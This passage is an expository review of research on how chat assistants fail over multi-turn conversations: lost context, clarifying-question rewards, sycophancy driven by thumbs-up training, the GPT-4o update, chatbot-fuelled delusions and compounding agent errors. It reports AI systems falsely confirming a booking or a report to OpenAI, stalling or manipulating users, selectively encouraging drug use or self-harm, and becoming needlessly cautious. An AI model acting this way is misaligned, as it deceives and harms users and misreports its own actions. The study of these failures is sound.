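*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports an independent test with the same sharded instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o and 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. The test scored only the final answer, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Within this test, Luna's loss was about 30 percent smaller than GPT-4o's.

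In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found smaller losses on some tasks when the user held back details and added them over two later turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT 5.5 completed correctly. The last column shows the results when the user instead changed to a related task twice.

| Task | Full request at once | Details added later | Task changed |
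|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 99.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 76.0 | 65.0 |
| Web-style search | 65.0 | 46.0 | 62.0 |
| Software engineering | 86.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |

Each task had between 50 and 200 problems, so a difference of three or four points could be chance. The drop in search is harder to attribute to chance. Reminding GPT 5.5 at every turn of exactly what the user currently wanted helped with database queries but didn't bring its score back to 80 percent. This suggests that the model's difficulty goes beyond remembering the request.

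*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the loss beyond the original tasks, on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model can look up documents. Evidence from longer tool-using dialogues is harder to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on second follow-ups, but the automatic judge was not given tool results from earlier subtasks, which may have distorted the comparison.

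So models from 2026 still show the effect. It has become small for strong models on simple tasks with few missing details, but it remains substantial on harder tasks.

### Is preference training the cause?

Laban and colleagues measured a loss but did not compare ways of training, so their results can't show that preference training caused it. The simulated user also reveals the next shard whether or not the assistant asks, so an assistant could do well without asking any questions if it waited for the facts or revised its answer properly when they arrived. The experiment therefore measures failures to revise as well as failures to ask.

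Li and colleagues tested how an assistant's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took completed sharded conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 51 percent of failures into successes and 15 percent of successes into failures. The average gain over all tasks was only 2.7 points because the effect varied so much between them. Removing the old replies helped with calls to software tools but hurt with code, where earlier drafts were evidently useful.

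They then took conversations that had failed even though the model could solve the full version, and replaced one reply at a time. In 48 percent of the 157 such conversations with right-or-wrong answers, changing a single earlier reply was enough to correct the result. Some of these corrections may be luck. When the researchers repeated 60 of the changes with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. Even so, an early reply can decide the outcome several turns later.

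Other experiments show that training can reduce the loss, but not what caused it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models such as Llama 3.1 8B recover most of it when they learn from their own answers to fully specified requests and learn to hold off answering while information is missing. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep a short running summary of the conversation. The model's accuracy improved even when it later had the whole history to read.

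To test the cause directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on ratings of the next reply and another on the results of whole conversations, then give both the same incomplete requests. Research on training assistants to ask questions has come fairly close to this.

### Waiting one exchange before giving the label

Zhang and colleagues propose a small change to how preferences are collected. The annotator sees a request and several candidate replies, some questions and some direct answers. The annotator answers each question, reads what the assistant says next, and only then chooses the best of the original replies, so a question gets credit if it led to the right answer.

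They combine the judgements of several annotators, because people can mean different things by the same words. If k people send a request, a question's score is

(1/k) × the number of people who receive the answer they wanted after replying to it.

A direct answer's score is the share of people whose intended answer it matches. In the London example, guessing "cheapest" scores 0.6. If the assistant always finds the right flight once it knows what the user wants, asking a question scores higher, at 1. If it finds the right flight only half the time after asking, the question scores 0.5, which is lower than the guess. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages questions that don't improve the score.

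Zhang and colleagues used language models in place of human annotators in their experiments. The requests were real search queries with short factual answers. Of the 1,960 test questions, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 acceptable answers each. They scored each system by F1, which is high only if the system gives most of the answers that users wanted and few that they didn't.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
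|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, with several guesses | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks first, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks first, labels from a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks first, labels given after the next exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last two rows show the effect of waiting, since the model learned from the same pairs of candidate questions in both and only the source of the labels differed. The single-turn reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of replies, but it predicted poorly which questions would help, and with Llama 3 its labels made the results slightly worse. Because each pair contained only questions, this comparison doesn't test the original suspicion that a single-turn reward model rates answers above questions.

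Asking also helped on questions that had only one acceptable answer, raising F1 with Llama 2 from about 25 to 38. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the original question is unambiguous. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user, who knew the answer, gave hints. The researchers removed replies that stated the answer, but the remaining replies could still have narrowed the possibilities.

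Learning when to ask proved harder than learning what to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer directly asked 56 percent of the time and reached an F1 of 24.3. When the researchers kept this rate but chose at random which requests to ask about, F1 was 23.4, about one point lower. The trained model was better at recognising requests it could already answer correctly, with 62 percent accuracy compared with 55 percent for random choice.

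### Sampling the rest of the conversation

One further exchange is enough for a factual question. Writing an article or debugging a program can take many, and the value of an early question may not appear until near the end. Wu and colleagues therefore score a reply by playing the conversation forward several times and averaging the results. They call the score a multiturn-aware reward, or MR:

MR(reply) = the average of R\*(whole conversation) over possible futures.

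R\* is a score for the complete conversation, made up of three parts:

R\* = task success + engagement − min(λ × length, 1).

A reference solution or a set of tests determines task success. A language model scores how engaging the conversation was from 0 to 1. The last term is a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how severe it is. The penalty can't exceed 1, so once a conversation reaches that limit, making it longer doesn't increase the penalty.

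In the London example, suppose the program continues the conversation three times after each opening. The recommendation leads to a suitable booking in one of the three continuations and the question does in all three, so their scores on task success alone are 0.33 and 1. A developer can use these scores as labels in ordinary preference training or as rewards in reinforcement learning. This is short-sighted training with far-sighted approval, except that the foresight comes from a simulation instead of a rater. Since the reward is for the whole conversation, extra pleasant turns don't each add to it.

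Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. It received a goal, such as an article to reproduce or a programming problem to solve, and wrote in the style of the user's earlier messages. How good the forecast is depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

A programming request in the paper shows how the choice of reward changes which reply scores higher. The simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A writes the function immediately, but also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. Reply B asks what the user wants.

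- A language model that rated the helpfulness of each reply preferred A, because it looked more complete.
- Task success gave both replies zero, since A was wrong and B hadn't written any code yet.
- Adding engagement and length favoured B slightly.
- MR favoured B by a wide margin, especially when it looked two or three turns ahead.

This is a single case, and the rater was a model, but it showed the same preference that Zhang and colleagues suspected in human annotators.

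The researchers also trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with different rewards on a document-editing task. Versions trained on immediate rewards did worse than those trained on MR, even when the immediate reward contained the same three ingredients. This is the best evidence here that when a reply is scored affects what the assistant learns. But it comes from one small model and one task, so it can't establish what caused the losses in commercial assistants.

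The full method improved results modestly. Compared with the original model instructed to ask questions, the best all-round version raised the share of maths problems solved from 12.5 to 16.5 percent and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11 to 13 percent. In document editing, the score for similarity to the target article rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The interactivity score rose much more, from 62 to 92 in document editing, but this is less surprising because engagement was part of the reward.

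### How far ahead to look

Every turn of look-ahead costs money. To compare two replies with three sampled futures each, looking two turns ahead, the program must generate 12 user messages and 12 assistant replies and score six conversations. Single-reply training needs none of this. Playing every conversation to its natural end would cost far more, so Wu and colleagues cap the number of future turns, and they tried caps of one, two and three. Results generally improved with a longer look-ahead, and they recommend two turns as a compromise.

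The right number of turns to look ahead depends on how long a question takes to prove useful. In conversation B of the original flight example, the booking came two turns after the airport question, so looking only one turn ahead would make the question look like a delay. Looking further ahead takes more computing and also makes the outcome harder to estimate. Later turns depend on more guesses about what the user would say, and the outcome reflects many choices besides the reply being rated, so a stable average requires more samples.

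### Comparing whole conversations

Another approach is to have the judge compare two complete conversations and let the algorithm infer which replies made the difference. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) tests this on simulated educational dialogues. All the versions trained on conversation-level preferences clearly beat those trained on single turns. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the method does better by that model's judgments, but not whether students would learn more.

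This means the judge doesn't have to predict where a question will lead, but it brings back the credit assignment problem. Wu and colleagues criticise such methods for not isolating the effect of individual replies. MR isolates that effect by holding the conversation fixed up to one reply and varying only what comes next.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) addresses a different weakness, in the conversations used for training. In stored conversations like those Meta used for its characters, another model, or an earlier version of the same one, wrote the previous replies. In use, the assistant must continue from its own replies, including its mistakes, and these can differ more and more from anything it trained on. The paper's method, REFUEL, has the current model write the earlier turns as well, then trains it by regression on how alternative continuations compare. REFUEL improved as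 the conversation went on, while simple extensions of single-turn training got worse.

The experiments by Li and colleagues help explain why this could matter. If an assistant's earlier replies can ruin its later ones, it needs practice at recovering from the replies it actually writes.

### When questions become a nuisance

One objection is that people dislike being questioned. Someone who asks for a flight to London may be happy with a reasonable guess they can correct, and may give up after a second or third question.

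Wu and colleagues tested their assistant with 201 people recruited online, who wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. The trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent compared with the original Llama model. Fifty-seven percent of its users rated their document as very good, compared with 39 percent for the original model. Later in the conversation, ratings of the trained assistant rose while ratings of the original model declined.

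The third assistant was the original model with an instruction to ask questions. It was the slowest of the three, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Instructing the model to ask questions therefore gave worse results than training it on what the questions achieved. But the trained assistant also made another participant repeat information they had already given.

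The trial's conditions favoured an assistant that asks a lot of questions. The participants had only a rough idea of what they wanted to write, and they were paid. They also had to continue for at least eight turns, whereas a customer in a hurry can leave. The participants judged the quality of their own documents.

On a separate set of questions that the assistant hadn't trained on, the cost is easier to see:

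| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with MR | 53% | 28% |

Training more than tripled the rate of useful questions and almost tripled the rate of needless ones. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how many requests are ambiguous and how much a needless question annoys people. If most requests are clear, the needless questions could easily outnumber the useful ones.

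One can state the condition for asking quite simply. If a direct answer would be right with probability p, an answer after clarification would be right with probability q, and a question costs the user c on the same scale, the assistant should ask when

q − p > c.

For the London request, p is 0.6. If q is 0.9, the question is worth asking as long as its burden on the user, c, is less than 0.3 of the value of a correct booking. Zhang and colleagues' rule effectively sets c close to zero, because it prefers a question whenever asking satisfies even slightly more people. Wu and colleagues penalize length, which approximates c by the amount of text.

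*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) describes a benchmark that penalizes models for extra turns. K2-Think V2 worked out what the user wanted relatively often, but it took so many turns that its total reward was strongly negative. GPT 4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before replying, came closer to the best possible reward than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The penalty also matters during training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes models that learn to decline questions they can't answer and to say what information is missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became much too cautious and its accuracy on those questions fell sharply. A penalty of 1 led to higher accuracy and fewer needless refusals than a penalty of 0.5. An assistant rewarded for asking questions could presumably learn to ask them needlessly too.

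For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) avoids simulating the rest of the conversation by rewarding questions for four properties. They must be specific to the problem, answerable by the user, not already answered in the problem description, and about the kinds of information that most affect success. To identify those kinds of information, the researchers first measured which missing details hurt results most. Scoring a question this way takes less computation than sampling the conversations that could follow, and it can still favour questions over confident guesses. It works only if the same details matter in new tasks as in those earlier ones.

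## Approval given before the consequences are known

A clarifying question often turns out to be more useful than it looked when the user first read it. Flattery, false reassurance and overconfident advice tend to look more useful at first than they turn out to be. They please the user at once, and any harm appears turns, days or months later. In conversation A, for example, the user finds out about the late landing only on Friday.

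Anyone who rates a reply straight away has to guess how it will turn out. Roughly,

rating = how good the reply seems now + how well the user expects it to turn out,

whereas what the reply is worth to the user is

value = how good the reply seems now + how well it actually turns out.

Training favours the replies with the highest ratings, and a reply can get a high rating by raising the user's expectations without meeting them. Users' errors therefore don't average out the way merely imprecise guesses would. Suppose the assistant mentions the late landing in half of its conversations and gets a rating of 0.5, and omits it in the other half and gets 0.9. Training will make the omission more common, even if every user would have rated it 0.1 on Friday.

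A longer horizon doesn't solve this, because if nobody asks the user again on Friday, there is no later reward to count. Wu and colleagues valued clarifying questions by simulating the user's later turns, but that method helps here only if the simulation continues as far as the airport.

### Ratings before and after regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how real users rate conversations that could harm them. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

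One language model filtered out conversations where this rarely arises, such as coding help. A larger model then rated each of the three risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, letting a mistaken statistic pass counts as mild and confirming a delusion counts as severe. For actions, asking whether to send a message now is at the low end of the scale, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is at the high end.

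More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model could often confuse mild with moderate and still pass. The later analysis of user ratings uses the boundary between mild and moderate as its cutoff.

Severe cases were rare, but mild ones occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

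To see what users thought, the researchers applied the same classification to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8 percent of them a thumbs up, which is the baseline in the table. The last column covers conversations with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

| Risk | Severe potential in the December week | Thumbs-up rate where potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate where the user seemed to have been affected |
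|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments taken from the AI | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions against the user's own values | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

This is what one would expect if people like advice until they learn its consequences, but the study didn't ask the same people twice. The two right-hand columns describe different sets of conversations. The last column also partly selects for regret, because the classifier identified harmful actions by looking for users who regretted them and blamed the AI, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Such users naturally tend to click thumbs down. The value-judgment group may also be small, since the researchers found no such cases in the December week.

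Users may also have been rating only the last message. The thumbs buttons sit under a single reply, but the researchers classified the whole conversation up to that point and treated each rating as a verdict on all of it. The data cannot show how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

Users choose which conversations to rate, and they probably pick the unusually good and unusually bad ones, so the ratings are a poor guide to the average user. This is less of a problem here, because a developer who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is using the same self-selected data. Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern in every domain, so the higher ratings don't come simply from people being more generous about personal topics.

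Users who never come back matter most for training, because their original approval stays in the data even if they later regret it. For example, someone might give a drafted message a thumbs up, send it, lose a friend over it and never return to the conversation. The study could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so it probably missed most such cases.

The top row of the table is harder to explain by timing alone, because waiting for the consequences helps only if the user can recognise them. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations above the baseline. Most of them still expressed those beliefs and voiced no regret.

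### What a preference model does with this

Developers rarely train on raw clicks alone. They use reward models, also called preference models, which can reflect other standards too. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers wrote 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies and kept the 360 that drew the most such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the best reply from the first few, then from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering replies among its picks hardly changed as the groups grew. That share would have risen if the model had tended to score disempowering replies higher than others, and fallen if it had tended to score them lower.

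This preference model neither shared nor corrected the bias in the thumbs data, so an assistant that tended to validate too much before training would probably still do so afterwards. The prompts were artificial, though, and the model that judged the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference.

### Training an assistant on immediate approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model on users' immediate reactions. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated it thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

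One of their four settings is close to the flight example. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds, it learned three ways to avoid doing so:

- It told the user that the booking had gone through.
- It tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.
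- It carried on as if it hadn't tried to book yet and asked for more details.

A real traveller would eventually discover that the confirmation was false, but the simulated conversation ended after two turns. The request for more details shows that asking a question can also be a way of stalling.

In another setting, users told the assistant about a temptation, such as returning to drug use, and liked replies that encouraged them to give in. The researchers then made the setting more realistic by having only 2 percent of users respond this way. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average rating across all users would hardly reveal this. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, didn't reveal it either.

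Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect, even when it made up 75 percent of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues decided in advance how the simulated users would react, so the experiment shows what training does when some users reward bad advice, but not how many real people would reward it. The conversations were only one or two turns long. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective. This seems right as long as the reward is still the user's approval, because an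 assistant that plans further ahead has more turns in which to influence what the user will approve.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of the assistant's memory, fresher data and the extra reward based on thumbs ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings. Its account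 therefore supports the idea that immediate approval contributed, but not that it was the main cause.

Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which showed that people liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were positive.

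A trial of this kind can catch many faults but is poorly suited to catching this one. If immediate approval is misleading as a reward in training, it will be misleading in the same direction when a developer uses it to decide whether training went well. The expert testers were useful because they judged the replies by a different standard.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The company noticed the problem quickly because the flattery was obvious and affected everyone. A model that flattered only 2 percent of users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, might have stayed in use much longer.

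### Conversations that drift over weeks

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Brooks had no history of mental illness. The conversation took about 300 hours over three weeks, and Google's Gemini helped him see that the discovery wasn't real. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by May, so that update can't fully explain what happened.

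Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes how ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to build a tractor beam and to warn government agencies about security flaws. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it said that it had done so and that people would review it. ChatGPT had no way to report the conversation, so this was a false confirmation like the one in the booking example, but given to a much more vulnerable user.

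Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the failure, which had built up over weeks. Their first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A later one suggested that he give a thumbs down to any incorrect or otherwise problematic ChatGPT response, but that button rates only single messages.

Adler also checked some of the conversations for replies that reinforce delusions, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to study ChatGPT and emotional well-being. The news site Futurism reports that more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent affirmed that Brooks was unique. The classifiers score single messages, so step-level signals can catch this kind of failure if they measure the right thing. A classifier for excessive agreement could have flagged messages that Brooks welcomed at the time.

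A chatbot's agreement can gradually make a user confident even if no single message is very persuasive. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1 percent chance that their theory is right, and treats each agreeable reply as twice as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double with each reply, so after ten replies they are 1,024 to 99 and the user is about 91 percent confident. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the theory was right, its replies were not evidence for the theory.

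In this example, the user's mistake is trusting the chatbot's agreement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that sycophancy can cause delusional spiraling even in people who reason perfectly from the evidence they get. Sycophantic chatbots often invent evidence that supports the user's view, so even a careful reasoner can be working from false evidence.

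### What the chat logs show

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled each message for 28 kinds of content, such as claims that the chatbot is conscious. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters in 77.9 percent of 560 sampled judgments.

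More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, though the paper also gives the figure as more than 80 percent. In 37.5 percent of their messages, the chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as highly significant. The researchers noticed that the chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, extended it a little and told them it had grand implications. Each reply could pass as encouragement, but the user's next message started from the extended version.

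Affection showed a similar pattern. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was conscious. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. A developer who looked only at engagement would count these longer conversations as a success.

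Some replies were clearly dangerous even when read without the rest of the conversation. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent.

The logs can't show how common such spirals are, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, partly through a support group, and left out logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who discussed similar ideas with a chatbot and came to no harm. They also can't tell whether romantic messages prolong conversations or whether people who are already deeply involved write more of them. Many of the users kept coming back for months, but the study didn't examine ratings, so it doesn't show that they would have clicked thumbs up.

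Sharma and colleagues' much larger sample supports escalation, at least for beliefs. In most conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users asked for validation, received it and built on it. Conversations about value judgments and actions were more often stable, and users kept returning for another verdict or script. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed a delusion that grew over several conversations.

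### What developers have changed

Soon after withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users look good. This gives the expert testers' doubts more weight against users' immediate approval.

Changing the reward itself is harder. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it was revising how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't explain how it would measure this. Its longer account a few days later covers testing and release decisions but doesn't return to the subject.

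OpenAI later told Nolan that it had improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, with more referrals to professional help and suggestions to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long chats, and breaks address that weakness at the level of the whole conversation.

Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. It also says that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and it suggests studying users over longer periods. Adler pointed out, in a post quoted by Santa Clara University, that companies have a reason to publish the more flattering results.

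Tests by outside researchers show uneven progress. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes an experiment in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model pushed back. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots by having them continue 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, and the chatbots still showed the behaviours associated with such spirals. The test is demanding because each history already contains many turns of another chatbot's agreement, but a real user who switches models mid-conversation puts the new model in the same position.

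### The case for trusting users

Most approval is deserved. A user who thanks an assistant for fixing a spreadsheet is usually right, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Even among conversations about relationships, more than 90 percent had at most mild potential for harm. A developer who discounted users' ratings because of the rare bad cases could easily make the assistant worse for everyone else.

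Another objection is that adults are entitled to take advice, hand over decisions and make mistakes, and that a company is being paternalistic if it decides it knows better. Sharma and colleagues partly agree. They write that deference isn't harmful in itself, and that an AI which replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it does so with good intentions. They also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

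One of the researchers' examples shows how easily a developer could go too far. A user with a report due at 5 p.m. hasn't eaten by 1 p.m., is too tired to think and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers' grader classified the first reply as supporting disempowerment, but the preference model scored it much higher than the second, at 0.84 compared with −0.14, and many people would also prefer it.

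However, a developer can respect users' judgment without relying on their first reaction. If the assistant asks a month later whether its advice helped, the user is still the judge but knows more about how things turned out. Someone who regretted sending a message the assistant drafted could then say so.

Late ratings also have problems. Few people would answer, and those with a grievance might be the most likely to. People may blame good advice for a bad outcome that was due to bad luck. Late ratings are more accurate, but they make credit assignment harder, because after a month it is difficult to tell which of several dozen replies made the difference.

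Late ratings also fail for people who have come to believe something false, because they may go on approving. Someone other than the user then has to decide that the conversation failed, which makes the charge of paternalism harder to avoid. That charge is weaker when the dispute is about facts. Whether Brooks's mathematics worked didn't depend on his values, and he would have been just as free to carry on if the assistant had told him plainly that his mathematics didn't work.

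## Agents whose steps look right and whose tasks fail

Accurate scores for single steps don't guarantee a good result either. Suppose an agent working on its own books the flight from the earlier example, and a program checks each tool call. The agent searches Friday's flights, compares the fares, picks one under $300 and pays for it. Every call is valid, but the flight lands at 5 p.m. because the agent left out the 3 p.m. limit when it summarised the request for itself.

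Agents also fail long tasks in a more ordinary way, by making one small mistake among many steps, such as mistyping a date. A better check on single steps would catch that mistake but not the missing time limit, because no single call is wrong in that case.

### How small errors compound

If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to work out how long a task can get before the success rate falls to a given level s:

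H = ln(s) / ln(p),

where p is the accuracy of a single step.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 |

An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task ten times longer.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same regardless of earlier steps and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and dropping them changes the result a lot. Suppose agents get 1 percent of all steps wrong, but all the errors fall in 2 percent of trajectories, where half the steps are wrong. Then 98 percent of the tasks succeed. If the errors are instead independent but the agent fixes nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting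 error, and the agent completes about 90 percent of 100-step tasks.

### Agents that repeat their errors

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary in which each word stands for a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

Most of the models tested almost always got the first turn right. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, 86 percent of the runs would still have been free of mistakes by then. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of the two, but keeping track of the total was harder.

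Accuracy on single turns also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models handled a long, correct history well, but they still did worse when it contained mistakes.

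Self-conditioning, in which each error makes the next one more likely, matters only if the agent can still recover after an error, so it has no effect on tasks that a single error is enough to fail. Sinha and colleagues judged that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures in three more realistic agent tests resembled self-conditioning, though they had to rely on descriptions of what went wrong.

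Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the same way. Another is that the models could no longer see their earlier reasoning and worked out each turn from scratch. Asking models to check their previous total before answering gave mixed results, partly because the checks contained errors too.

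Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

A later experiment, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), separates three things a model has to do over hundreds of steps: recognise records it has seen before, process the current one and keep a count. Without extra text, recognition got worse over time while the count stayed correct. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in every run. Repeating the rules before each step also did harm, with recognition errors appearing within 25 steps in every run, but listing the codes already seen reduced such errors.

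### Long tasks in 2026

Agents now do far better on multi-step tasks than they would if their errors were independent. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected subtasks in simulated business software, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a sensor reading. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the subtasks when it did them separately. If its errors were independent, it would have passed about 35 percent of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7 percent.

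Part of this gap arises because the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so some early mistakes don't count. Wan and colleagues think clustering explains the rest, since a model that handles the first subtasks in a given system usually handles the later ones.

Newer models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The drop was much smaller when the same model worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model also affects the result.

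Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task is harder to establish. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant risk of failing for every minute the task would take a human. He later withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But the risk can appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. If half of all tasks carry a 0.1 percent risk per step and the other half a 10 percent risk, overall success is 67 percent at 10 steps, 55 percent at 20 and 45 percent at 100.

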